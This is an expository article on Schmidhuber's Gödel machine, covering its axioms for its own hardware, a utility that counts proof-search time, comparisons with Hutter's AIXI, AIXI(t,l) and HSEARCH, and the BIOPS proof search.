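# The Gödel machine's description of its own hardware and proof-search time

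## Before 2003: universal agents that did not count their own thinking time

A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a computer program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its utility, a formal measure of success that its designer supplies. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA near Lugano, published the design in September 2003. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The program starts with axioms, which are statements it assumes to be true. They describe the computer it runs on, its initial code and the computing resources each instruction uses. The machine's utility calculation therefore includes the time it spends searching for proofs, along with everything else it does.

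The Gödel machine was unusual in counting its own thinking time. The most general designs of the preceding years either assumed that an agent's thinking took no time or put that time in a constant and ignored the constant. Marcus Hutter, who was also at IDSIA and worked on one of Schmidhuber's research grants, developed these designs, and Schmidhuber compared the Gödel machine with them at length.

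### An environment that waits

Most theory about goal-seeking programs begins with a loop in which an agent acts and its environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a perception. Each perception includes a numerical reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) models the agent and the environment as Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer) joined by two shared tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes its perceptions on the other. Neither can read a symbol before the other has written it, so the environment does not change between a perception and the next action, whether the agent needs ten computing steps or 10^100.

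Hutter calls each round a cycle, but Schmidhuber uses that word for a single tick of the hardware, so calling Hutter's rounds "turns" avoids confusion. Hutter's agent maximises the sum of rewards from the present turn to the last, and no term in that sum depends on how much computing went into a turn.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the most ambitious agent of this kind. It does not know its environment, so it considers every program that could be generating its perceptions. It weights each program of l bits by 2^(−l), which makes shorter programs count more. Ray Solomonoff had devised this precise form of Occam's razor in the 1960s for pure prediction. AIXI then considers every possible sequence of actions and perceptions up to its last turn, averages the rewards over the weighted environments, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average reward. Hutter claims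 that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. AIXI is uncomputable. An algorithm can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

One of Hutter's examples shows that AIXI's definition leaves out computing time. Suppose AIXI receives a message encrypted with RSA, a common public-key cipher, along with the public key. The rule for recovering the original message is short, so AIXI has very little to learn, and the task is easy when measured in turns. Carrying out the rule means finding the two large prime factors of the key, which is extremely slow, but that time does not count against AIXI. Hutter regards this separation of learning speed from computing speed as one of the key insights behind the theory. In an earlier short version, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic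 Probability* (2000), he had already limited the claim of optimality, saying that no program should learn significantly faster "in terms of interaction cycles".

### Sharing time among programs

A version of AIXI that could run needs some way of searching through programs. The model for such searches is universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as splitting a number into its prime factors, where one multiplication shows whether an answer is right. The method runs all possible programs side by side, gives each program of l bits the fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, checks whatever each program prints, and stops at the first correct answer. A suitable coding of the programs keeps the fractions from adding up to more than one. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that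 if some program of l bits would solve the problem in time τ, including checking, the whole search takes at most 2^l·τ.

If the program that does the job is 20 bits long and needs one second, the search finishes within about 12 days. For a 40-bit program with the same running time, it may need some 35,000 years. This slowdown factor depends only on the program and stays the same however large the number to be factorised. Computer scientists write O(f) for "at most a constant times f". This notation ignores constant factors, so universal search counts as optimal even when it turns one second into 35,000 years. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) treats such results as close to an academic exercise, a demonstration that the O() notation can be practically irrelevant.

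Universal search has a worse problem for agents than the constant. It tries things out, but an agent with one life cannot try out whole ways of behaving. Schmidhuber notes in *Gödel Machines* (2003) that fully testing a single behaviour would use up the agent's life, leaving no time to apply the result. The agent therefore has to establish in advance what a behaviour would achieve, and Hutter did this by requiring a proof.

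### Formal systems, proofs, consistency and soundness

A formal system consists of a fixed language for writing formulas, some formulas accepted without proof (the axioms), and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. For example, a very small formal system about a counter inside a computer could have formulas of the form "at cycle t the counter reads n" and their negations. Its only axiom is "at cycle 1 the counter reads 1". Its only rule lets us derive "at cycle t+1 the counter reads n+1" from "at cycle t the counter reads n".

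A proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A proof that the counter reads 3 at cycle 3 has three lines: the axiom, the formula for cycle 2, and the formula for cycle 3.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The counter system is consistent, since its rule never yields a negation. Adding the axiom "at cycle 3 the counter does not read 3" would make it inconsistent.

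A system is sound if it proves only true statements, so the soundness of a system that describes a counter depends on how the actual counter behaves. If the actual counter jams at 2, the original system is still consistent, but it proves something false about cycle 3. Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but this example shows that a consistent system can be unsound. Consistency may therefore not be enough for a machine that reasons about its own hardware.

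Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can eventually find any proof that exists by generating every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. But this is slow because there are nearly 2^(L+1) strings of up to L bits, and checking one takes on the order of L² steps.

### AIXI(t,l): proof search before the first turn

Hutter's computable relative of AIXI limits each program to t computing steps per turn and a length of l bits. The basic idea is to run every program within these limits on every turn and perform the best action that any of them proposes. Because the value AIXI would assign to an action is uncomputable, each program also prints an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. The agent considers only programs for which a proof of at most L bits shows that the estimate never exceeds the true expected reward, as AIXI defines it. Since none of these programs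 can overestimate its reward, the agent can safely take the action with the highest estimate.

Before the first turn, AIXI(t,l) writes out all strings of L bits, finds those that are proofs of the required kind, and keeps the programs they concern, dropping any longer than l. On each turn it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far, sets the estimate of any program that has not finished within t steps to zero, and carries out the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that AIXI(t,l) is at least as good, judged by these estimates, as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

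Each turn takes on the order of t·2^l steps, with the same large factor as in universal search. The preparation takes far more. Hutter's first report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives it as order L·2^L, the form Schmidhuber quotes, while the later versions give L²·2^L, which includes the time to check each proof. According to the report, this one-time preparation takes much longer than any reasonable number of turns, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Proofs of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, are hardly long enough to state anything of interest about a program, let alone prove it. By the later formula, they already require about 10^34 steps, or some 400 million years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second.

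None of this lowers the agent's score. The proof search happens before turn 1, when there is no reward to lose. The comparison with rival programs also assumes that the environment waits. A rival answers within t steps, while AIXI(t,l) may take 2^l times as long, so the comparison is fair only if the environment gives both as much time as they need.

### HSEARCH: proof search inside a constant

Hutter's other design, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, has no environment to act in. It takes an exact specification of a problem, or a slow program that solves it, and looks for faster programs that provably give the same answers. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes it as a search through all proofs in a formal system, whereas Levin's search goes through all programs.

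Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The textbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one whose number of steps grows only as n^2.81. Hutter did not know whether any method takes time proportional to n² log n. If one exists, along with a proof that it is correct and that fast, HSEARCH also multiplies sufficiently large matrices in time proportional to n² log n, even if no one has discovered the method.

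It does so by running three processes at once. One, with 10% of the computing time, lists proofs and picks out those which show that a program p solves the problem within a time bound t_p. Another, also with 10%, works out what these bounds come to for the input at hand, and shares its time among them by length, as in universal search. The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program currently has the best bound, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, starting afresh each time, until one of the runs ends in an answer. For an input x the total time is at most

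5·t_p(x) + d_p·(time needed to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

for every program p that has the required proof. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p and not on x. In the 2002 paper Hutter could bring the 5 down to just above 4 and no further. The web page for his later book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the factor as 1+ε, with ε as small as one likes, and that is the figure in Schmidhuber's account.

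The constant c_p accounts for the proof search time and grows in proportion to 2 to the power of the proof's length. Schmidhuber estimates that the constant slowdowns in Hutter's designs typically lie far beyond 10^1000. A proof of about 3,300 bits, or some four hundred characters, is enough to reach that number. HSEARCH can save its list of programs between inputs and so incur c_p only once, but even one such search would take too long to be practical.

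Schmidhuber's complaint that HSEARCH "ignores the costs of proof search" is only partly fair. Hutter's bound counts every step of the search. He calls his bounds on the constants tremendous and offers his paper as another warning against trusting O() notation. But HSEARCH cannot adjust its proof search in response to the time it takes. It always gives a tenth of its time to listing proofs, whatever the problem or the prospects of success, and no part of the algorithm can change that share or stop the search because it is not worth continuing.

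The formal system in which HSEARCH searches for proofs contains no proof that HSEARCH itself is correct, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. Such a proof would amount to the system proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Hutter's argument that the algorithm works therefore has to be made from outside the system.

### Reward by the clock

Schmidhuber measures time by the hardware clock. In each clock cycle, the machine carries out one elementary operation and the environment also changes. The machine has a single life, which ends at cycle T, and its utility is typically the expected sum of rewards from the current cycle to T.

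Suppose the machine's lifetime T is one million cycles and its present behaviour earns 1 unit of reward per cycle, for a total of one million. Suppose also that a search which occupies the machine completely, and earns nothing while it lasts, would find a behaviour that earns 2 units per cycle. If the search takes 400,000 cycles, the total rises to 1.2 million. If it takes 600,000, the total falls to 800,000, and the machine would have done better not to search. A sum over turns favours the better behaviour in both cases, and the O() notation does not distinguish the two searches. With a preparation phase of 10^34 steps, the machine's lifetime would end before its first action. In one of Schmidhuber's own examples, the reward depends directly on the time taken. The machine must settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for a reward of 1/t, where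 t is the time it takes to produce and verify the first proof.

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber sketched a remedy that takes less computation and never runs for 10^1000 steps. In each round, a learner spends a set amount of computing time improving its model of the world, then a set amount using that model to choose an action. But the designer sets the allowance for improving the model in advance, and the learner has no way of finding out whether it is too large or too small. To correct it, the learner would have to weigh the likely benefit of a thousand more steps of search against the time they would take, and include its own program in the calculation. Schmidhuber asked whether a machine could do that, and so whether its proofs could cover the time its own proof searcher uses.

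## 2003: axioms for the machine's own hardware, program and clock

A Gödel machine's proof searcher is a program that runs on the same hardware as the rest of the machine's software. If the machine has axioms that describe this hardware exactly, it can work out what its programs, including the proof searcher, will do and how long they will take. Schmidhuber therefore began with a formal model of a computer.

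### One operation per cycle

The model numbers the cycles of the machine's life from t = 1 to T, with one hardware operation in each. The state s(t) is everything the machine has in storage at cycle t, written as one long string of bits: its software, its working notes, any unfinished proof and its clock. The environment state Env(t) is the condition of everything outside the machine. One rule connects each cycle to the next:

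s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

The function F represents the hardware. It maps the storage contents s(t) and the state of the environment in one cycle to the storage contents in the next. For a Turing machine, s(t) encodes the tape contents, the positions of the reading heads and the machine's internal state, and F is the table that determines its next move. For an ordinary processor, s(t) covers the memory, the registers and the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) adds recurrent neural networks, whose units feed signals back to one another. In that case, the initial program is a pattern of activity across the units.

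Applying the rule twice gives s(3) = F(F(s(1), Env(1)), Env(2)), and so on for later cycles. The starting state and the environment's behavior over time together determine everything that happens inside the machine. The environment may be random and may react to what the machine does. Unlike the environment in Hutter's model, it does not wait for the machine's next action.

### The clock and three other variables

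Schmidhuber names four parts of the state. The first, *time*, holds the number of the current cycle in binary. It starts at 1, and the hardware adds 1 to it in every cycle. Going from 7 to 8 (0111 to 1000) changes four digits, while going from 8 to 9 changes only one. In the worst case every digit changes, and there are 20 digits around the millionth cycle. On average fewer than two digits change, so updating the clock takes little work per cycle however long the machine runs.

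Programs can read the clock, stored in *time*, but only the hardware can write to it. Even a rewrite that replaces all of the machine's software cannot change *time*, so the machine cannot make its remaining life look longer by setting the clock back.

The variable *x* holds inputs from the environment. It can change only if a program executed an instruction requesting input in the previous cycle. The environment does not stop between requests, so a machine that rarely requests input misses what happens in between. Schmidhuber says inputs should come far enough apart for a program to copy one into its own storage before the next arrives.

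The variable *y* holds outputs, such as control signals for a robot. It starts at 0.

The variable *p* holds the software, which has two main parts at cycle 1. The policy, e, deals with the environment and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite of *p* would be useful. Both need cycles from the same hardware.

### What a cycle is worth

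The machine's goal at any cycle is to maximise its utility u, for which Schmidhuber gives this typical formula:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ Σ r(τ), for τ from *time* to T | s, Env ]

Here r(τ) is the reward that arrives at cycle τ, and Σ sums these rewards from the current cycle to the last. E_μ is the expected value of that sum, given the present state of the machine and its environment, where μ is the probability distribution over the ways the environment might behave. The designer may not know μ and only has to supply a set M of distributions that contains it.

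The sum starts at the clock reading, which is part of s. If T is 1,000 and the clock reads 401, the sum has 600 terms. It excludes rewards from the first 400 cycles, since nothing the machine does now can affect them.

A wasted cycle uses up one of those 600 places. If the machine would otherwise have earned 5 units of reward in that cycle and can never make them up, its utility is 5 units lower. The formula has no separate term for computing time. Computing reduces reward because the machine cannot use the same cycles for anything else.

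Spending a cycle on proof search therefore loses only the reward that the cycle's best alternative use would have brought. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 for each answer, expects an answer every 100 cycles, and the policy needs 10 cycles to produce one. The proof searcher can then use the other 90 cycles without reducing the reward. If it takes 95, the policy has too few cycles left, every answer is late, and the rewards stop. One of the simplest self-improvements Schmidhuber lists would change only how the proof searcher and the policy share time. The time split is part of *p*, so the machine, unlike HSEARCH, can change it.

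In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has to find a short closed route through all the points of a network. It receives a single reward at cycle T, equal to 1 divided by the length of the shortest route it has found, or 0 if it has found none. Time spent on proofs lowers this reward only if the machine would otherwise have used that time to find a shorter route.

Searching for a proof can also shorten a machine's life. In another example, a robot needs at least one litre of gasoline an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends when its tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years at the latest. If it has ten litres left and stands still for more than ten hours looking for a proof, it runs out of fuel and its lifetime ends.

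The formula also allows for long-term investments. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year lifetime that spends ten years building itself a faster computer from materials in its environment. If it receives no reward during those ten years and would otherwise receive it at a steady rate, the new computer has to raise that rate by more than a ninth to be worth building.

Schmidhuber describes a Gödel machine whose initial policy is Hutter's AIXI(t,l), in an environment that rewards pressing a lever repeatedly. With very simple axioms, the machine could find a short proof that it should break off AIXI(t,l)'s long preparation phase, which yields no reward, and start pressing the lever.

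### Six groups of axioms

To prove anything about its utility, the machine needs axioms. They are part of its initial software, and Schmidhuber sorts them into six groups.

**Hardware axioms** describe how the state changes from one cycle to the next. His example is a processor whose instruction pointer occupies the first 64 bits of storage. Bit 65 indicates whether the program is about to jump to another address. In words, the axiom reads:

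*For every cycle t after the first and before the last, and for every number n greater than 0 and less than 2^64 − 1: if the first 64 bits of the state at cycle t represent the number n, and bit 65 is 0, then the first 64 bits at cycle t+1 represent the number n+1.*

Under this axiom, the processor moves on to the next instruction unless it has to jump. The upper limit on n reflects the largest number that 64 bits can represent, 2^64 − 1. The axiom does not cover the step from cycle 1 to cycle 2, which would need its own axiom. A full description also needs axioms for what each instruction does and for the rest of the storage, which the instruction leaves unchanged.

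**Reward axioms** give the computational cost of each hardware instruction and the physical cost of outputs such as a robot's movements. They also assign values to inputs, such as a penalty when the robot bumps into something, and define how rewards and costs combine into a total for the machine's whole life. In Schmidhuber's example, only outside inputs can change bits 17 and 18, and the cumulative reward rises by 3 whenever both are 1. A designer who wants to save electricity could use these axioms to assign a small cost to every instruction. The utility formula above already accounts for lost time, but it adds up only r(τ), so the electricity cost counts only if the designer subtracts it from the reward or chooses a different formula.

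**Environment axioms** set out what the machine may assume about its environment. A weak assumption is that the environment follows some computable probability distribution, as in Hutter's theory. A stronger one is that the environment is a deterministic program drawn from Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are slow to compute. Another is that the current input always reveals the environment's full state. The strongest is that the environment is entirely predictable. Schmidhuber argues that a formal system can express all such assumptions, since "otherwise we could not write scientific papers about them".

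The uncertainty and string axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus, probability and statistics, and rules for handling strings of bits. Combined with the hardware and environment axioms, they allow proofs about the future, including bounds on expected rewards, costs and remaining lifetime. In Schmidhuber's example of such a theorem, if certain bits of the state and of the input have particular values, and more than 15,597 cycles remain, then there is a cycle within that period at which a certain six-bit pattern appears in the input with a probability above 99.8%.

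**Initial state axioms** describe s(1), the contents of storage at cycle 1. One might be "bits 7 to 9 of s(1) are 010". The initial software is part of s(1), so these axioms can include the complete text of the proof searcher.

**Utility axioms** contain the definition of u.

### Running time as a theorem

None of the six groups includes an axiom for the duration of proof search. The reward axioms specify the resources a single instruction uses, and the hardware axioms specify its effect. The machine has to use these axioms and a program's text to prove how long the program runs.

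A small loop shows how such a proof works. Suppose the machine's storage contains these four instructions, each of which takes one cycle:

1. Carry out one step of a calculation.
2. Add 1 to a counter.
3. Compare the counter with 250 and record whether it is lower.
4. If it is lower, go back to line 1. Otherwise go on to line 5.

Suppose also that at cycle 101 the counter stands at 0 and the instruction pointer is at line 1.

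A single pass through the loop starts at some cycle t with the pointer at line 1 and the counter at k, where k is less than 250. The pointer is at line 2 at cycle t+1, line 3 at t+2 and line 4 at t+3, by the pointer axiom. The counter is k+1 from cycle t+2 onwards, by the axiom for addition. At cycle t+4, by the axiom for jumps, the pointer is back at line 1 if k+1 is less than 250, and at line 5 if k+1 equals 250. So each pass takes four cycles and raises the counter by 1.

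The rest follows by induction, the rule that a statement holds for every number if it holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for a number, also holds for the next. The pass that begins with the counter at k starts at cycle 101 + 4k. This is true for k = 0, and since each pass takes four cycles, it is true for k + 1 whenever it is true for k. The last pass has k = 249 and starts at cycle 101 + 996 = 1,097. The pointer reaches line 5 four cycles later, at cycle 1,101, so the loop takes 1,000 cycles, from 101 to 1,100.

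No axiom contains the number 1,000 or the concept of a loop. The proof is also much shorter than the run, because one induction covers all 250 passes and would cover 250 million in the same number of lines. A machine can therefore prove how long a program will take in far less time than the program takes to run.

The proof searcher is made of the same kinds of instruction, so the same reasoning applies to it, but in practice its running time is harder to derive. The number of times its main loop repeats depends on how many attempts fail before one succeeds, and trying may be the only way to find that out. Schmidhuber acknowledges that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output.

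But the machine often needs only a comparison. Suppose it finds a three-instruction version of the loop, which will run N times, and making the change takes 40 cycles. The old version takes 4N cycles and the new one 3N, so the change saves time whenever N is more than 40. The machine can prove that N is more than 40 without knowing its exact value. Schmidhuber's example is a subroutine of the proof searcher that could run twice as fast. Whatever the exact utility, it may be easy to prove that the speed-up is worth the time needed to make the change, which is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime.

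A designer could instead have written the duration of proof search into the axioms, say as 10,000 cycles. The machine could not then have reasoned about a faster proof searcher, because its axioms would still have given 10,000 cycles after the change. When the duration follows from the code, it can change with the code, so the machine can evaluate changes to its own proof searcher.

### How a program can contain its own description

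Just as the proof about the loop started from the loop's text, a proof about the proof searcher has to start from the searcher's text, so the machine's initial software has to include a description of itself. This seems to lead to an infinite regress, because the description is part of the software and would have to contain a description of the description, and so on.

Schmidhuber answers this worry with a single remark, that "some software may include a program that can print the software". Such programs are well known to programmers, and the trick behind them also works in English:

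*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows this instruction will write down exactly the instruction itself. The quoted words appear in it once, with no further copy inside them, and the reader uses them twice, first as plain text and then as a quotation. A program can do the same with a stored copy of its working part. If the working part is 10,000 bits long, the whole program takes up a little over 20,000 bits. Gödel's self-referring formulas use a related method, in which every formula has a code number and a formula can include a recipe for calculating its own code number.

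The Gödel machine can generate its initial state axioms with one short rule instead of storing a list of them, because its programs can read the storage that holds its own software. For any positions m and n, the rule looks up the values of bits m to n at cycle 1 and produces an axiom stating those values. The rule also covers the bits that encode the rule itself.

This works only while the machine can still find out what its storage contained at cycle 1. The text of *p* stays the same until the first rewrite, but the working storage starts to change at once. The initial state axioms therefore only need to specify how to reconstruct the initial state, or parts of it. In a 2003 version of his report, Schmidhuber did not insist on a complete description, since many theorems about the machine's behaviour do not depend on every detail of its starting state. The proof about the loop needed the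 four instructions, the counter, the pointer and the knowledge that nothing else would interfere with them, but not the contents of the rest of the storage.

### From the first report to the journal article

Schmidhuber published the first three versions of his report on 25 September, 28 October and 11 December 2003, the fourth on 27 December 2004 and the fifth in December 2006. A conference paper came out in 2005 and the journal article in 2009.

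The basic treatment of computing costs was already in place in 2003. The reward axioms gave the cost of every instruction, and the sum of rewards began at the current cycle. Schmidhuber pointed out that a comparison between rewriting and carrying on takes into account the time needed to switch and to run the new program, since both use up part of the machine's remaining life. In version 4, he writes more broadly that the utility function takes into account the computational costs of all actions, including proof search. In the conference paper, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, he writes that the evaluation of utility does so "automatically". That is correct for computation time, but the designer has to build other costs, such as electricity, into the reward.

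Schmidhuber also changed his example of a hardware axiom. In 2003 the instruction pointer moved forward by 64 at each step, and from version 4 onwards it moves by 1. The conference paper still gives 64 in the text, directly above a formula that uses 1. These axioms were illustrations, and no one was running a machine on them. On a real Gödel machine, an error like this would have given the proof searcher false information about its own hardware.

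The treatment of uncertainty about the environment also changed. In 2003 the expected value in the utility formula referred to a single probability distribution, which the designer wrote into the axioms. From version 4 onwards the distribution may be unknown, as long as it belongs to the set M. The example theorem about the six-bit pattern, which covered one distribution in 2003, now covers all distributions in M. This makes it harder to prove, but it holds whichever distribution is the true one.

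The change that most affects how computing time is counted is where the sum ends. In 2003 and in version 4, it ended at the machine's expected lifetime. In the conference paper, version 5 and the 2009 article, it ends at T, the actual last cycle. This makes no difference if the designer knows T in advance. Suppose, however, that a machine is equally likely to live for 10 or 30 cycles, and that it can collect a reward of 100 at cycle 25 if it is still running. Its expected lifetime is 20 cycles. Under the older formula the sum stops at cycle 20, so at cycle 1 the reward is worth nothing, and the machine would give it up for a gain of one unit elsewhere. Under the later formula the reward is worth 50.

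If the machine survives past cycle 10 and can tell that it has, its expected lifetime rises to 30 and the older formula then includes the reward. By then the machine may already have rewritten itself so that it can no longer obtain the reward. The older formula was particularly unfavourable to proof search, which uses cycles early in the machine's life and brings its benefits late.

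## 2003: how the machine searches for proofs and times a rewrite

In the initial software that Schmidhuber describes, the designer chooses a fixed fraction of the hardware's cycles for the policy, and the proof searcher gets the rest. If the two share the processor equally, 1,000 steps of proof search take about 2,000 hardware cycles. This difference matters when the machine has to finish a proof before a particular cycle.

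### A search through programs that print proofs

Hutter's designs search through proofs in order of length, while the Gödel machine's first proof searcher searches through proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. This helps because a short program can print a very long proof. In the small formal system about a counter, for instance, the proof that the counter reads 1,000,000 at cycle 1,000,000 has a million lines, so a search in order of length would not reach it in any realistic time. A search through programs finds it early, because a program that applies the counter rule 999,999 times in a loop needs only a few instructions.

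A proof technique may read any part of the machine's state, including the inputs and the code of the proof searcher. It may write only to a reserved area of temporary storage and, through special instructions, to a few variables. These include *proof*, which holds the theorems derived so far, and *switchprog*, the candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. The searcher empties *proof* and the temporary storage before it tests the next technique.

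The search starts without information about which techniques will work, so the designer gives each technique w a probability P(w) in advance. If the programming language has K instructions, a simple choice is P(w) = K^(−l(w)), where l(w) is the number of instructions in w. The searcher reads each instruction of a technique only when the program so far requests it. No complete technique can therefore be the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

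Schmidhuber calls his method Bias-Optimal Proof Search, or BIOPS, and stresses that a Gödel machine could start with a different searcher. BIOPS adapts Levin's universal search and proceeds in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, the searcher runs every proof technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i), for at most 2^i·P(w) steps. A run ends sooner if the technique halts or makes an error, such as dividing by zero. The searcher then restores the temporary storage to its earlier contents, which takes about as long as running the technique did. The next phase allows each technique twice as many steps but restarts it from its first instruction.

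Because the probabilities add up to at most 1, the steps in phase i add up to at most 2^i. Take a technique with P(w) = 2^(−10) that needs 1,000 steps to complete its proof:

| Phase | Steps allowed for this technique | Most steps for all techniques in the phase | Most steps in all phases so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 2,046 |
| 15 | 32 | 32,768 | 65,534 |
| 19 | 512 | 524,288 | 1,048,574 |
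| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,150 |

The technique runs out of steps in phase 19 and succeeds in phase 20. The twenty phases together take fewer than 2^21 steps, or about 2.1 million, ignoring overheads. Restoring the storage roughly doubles that, and sharing the processor equally with the policy doubles it again, to about 8.4 million cycles.

### What Theorem 5.1 promises

Theorem 5.1 in Schmidhuber's 2009 article gives the general result for proofs of difficulty k. Here k is a whole number that depends on the task, such as the number of digits in a number to be factorised. If some unknown technique w needs at most f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k, no matter when it starts, then BIOPS needs at most O(f(k)) steps.

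The reason is the same as in the example. The technique succeeds no later than the first phase i for which 2^i·P(w) is at least f(k). The previous phase allowed it fewer than f(k) steps, so 2^i is less than 2·f(k)/P(w). Phases 1 through i together take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps, which is less than 4·f(k)/P(w). The factor 4/P(w) does not depend on k, so the O() notation drops it.

That factor can be enormous. In a language with 32 instructions, a program of only two instructions has P(w) = 2^(−10). A program of twelve has a probability of 2^(−60) and gets its first step in phase 60, by which time the earlier phases may have used about 10^18 steps. At a billion steps a second, that takes 36 years. Schmidhuber criticised Hutter's designs for hiding such constants, but his own initial searcher has one too. He notes that the theorem assumes the machine's lifetime is long enough to absorb this constant.

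He suggests two ways to reduce it. The designer can base P on something better than length, for example by giving higher probabilities to instructions that often follow one another in useful programs. The designer can also add helpful theorems about the searcher's behaviour to the axioms, so the machine does not have to prove them.

The utility function, unlike O() notation, counts every cycle, so replacing BIOPS with a faster searcher can increase utility. But BIOPS itself must find the first proof, and there may be no rewrite that can be proved useful.

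If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher freezes the technique that produced the proof, so that later techniques can read it, copy it or call it as a subroutine but cannot change it. For the next proof, it spends half its time on techniques that begin with the frozen one and half on new ones. If the frozen technique is no help, the search takes at most about twice as long as it would without it. Schmidhuber took this procedure from his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, an earlier method for solving a series of problems. He describes it as essentially "8-bias-optimal", meaning that if a technique has probability P(w) and needs f steps, the search succeeds within 8·f/P(w) steps in total. For the technique in the table, that is about 8.2 million steps.

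### The six proof instructions

A proof technique can use ordinary arithmetic, but only six special instructions affect *proof*, *switchprog* and the decision to rewrite:

- *get-axiom(n)* adds the nth axiom to the proof.
- *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the kth rule of inference to theorems m and n, and adds the result to the proof. If the rule does not fit the two theorems, the searcher abandons the technique.
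- *delete-theorem(m)* removes a theorem to free storage. The technique can no longer use that theorem to derive others.
- *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies bits m to n of the temporary storage into *switchprog*.
- *state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits m to n of the machine's state and adds a theorem recording what they contained.
- *check()* tests whether the proof justifies a rewrite and, if it does, starts one.

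A typical rule of inference is modus ponens, which derives B from the theorems "A" and "if A then B". A technique can choose useless axioms and combine them pointlessly, but it cannot write a line that does not follow, so the machine needs no separate program to verify finished proofs. This prevents only mistakes in reasoning, and false axioms can still lead to false theorems.

*delete-theorem* allows a proof to be longer than the storage available for it. The million-line counter proof needs only one previous line at any time, so a technique can delete each line as soon as it has derived the next.

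### Turning observations into theorems

The first four instructions manipulate strings of symbols without regard to what the machine is doing at the time. *state2theorem* connects the proof to the running machine. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls *state2theorem(6, 9)* at cycle 7,770,000 and obtains the theorem

s_{6:9}(7775555) = 1001

The theorem is that bits 6 to 9 of the state were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. Because it includes the time, it stays true even if the bits change one cycle later.

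The technique could in principle have derived the same theorem from the initial state and the hardware axioms by reasoning through more than seven million cycles. Schmidhuber accepts the observation instead, because the bits are already known once the computation has run. Observation is also the machine's only way to bring inputs from an unpredictable environment into a proof. The machine can use it to time a program as well. If a technique stores the clock reading before and after running the program, the machine can turn both readings into theorems and subtract. The result holds for that run only, whereas a proof from the program's text can cover every run.

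The 5,555 cycles between the call and the label are the time it takes to make sure that the bits are readable and to read the clock. The clock must be read carefully because it changes during the reading. For example, a program that reads a four-digit binary clock from left to right, one digit per cycle, starting at cycle 7, takes the first digit of 0111, the second of 1000, the third of 1001 and the fourth of 1010. It gets 0000, although the clock has never shown 0. The leading digits of a long-running clock rarely change, so *state2theorem* uses them to find a label that is certain to be correct.

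Other parts of the state are harder to read. The instruction pointer changes whenever the processor moves to another instruction, so reading it also changes it. Schmidhuber suggests that the hardware could copy such fast-changing variables to a reserved area every c cycles, which would at least make recent values readable. But the bits that a technique specifies may also include the working variables of the reading program itself. *state2theorem* therefore first tests whether the specified bits could change while it reads them. If they could, it adds nothing to the proof.

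The machine can sometimes deduce what it cannot observe. The proof about the four-instruction loop gave the position of the instruction pointer at every cycle from 101 to 1,101 without reading it. Other variables may be impossible to observe or deduce, and Schmidhuber compares this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring a quantity disturbs it. The obstacle is that the reading program occupies the same storage and processor as the thing it reads. The comparison is loose, since nothing about a deterministic computer is uncertain in Heisenberg's sense.

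Even the readable parts yield far more theorems than the machine can use. A state of only 1,000 bits has 500,500 stretches of consecutive bits, and each could give a theorem at every cycle. The search has to find techniques that pick out the relevant theorems.

The axioms can also let the machine accept certain marked inputs as theorems without proof, as a student might accept them from a teacher. Very short techniques can copy such inputs into *proof*, so the searcher tries those techniques early. Schmidhuber warns that this help may be dangerous. Whoever controls those inputs can put a false theorem into the proof.

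### The target theorem

The search ends when the last line of *proof* is a target theorem, which compares two versions of the machine's state at some cycle t1. In one version, s_on, the bit *switchbit* is 1. In the other, s_off, it is 0, and every other bit is the same. In symbols, the theorem is

u(s_on, Env(t1)) > u(s_off, Env(t1))

In words, the machine's utility from cycle t1 onwards is higher if *switchbit* is 1 at that cycle, so *switchprog* runs, than if *switchbit* is 0 and the machine keeps its present software.

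Both sides count from t1, so neither includes the time already spent on the proof. The left side includes the time *switchprog* needs to run, and the right side includes the time the present searcher would keep using. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem depends on the right side, because continuing the search includes any rewrites the searcher would find later.

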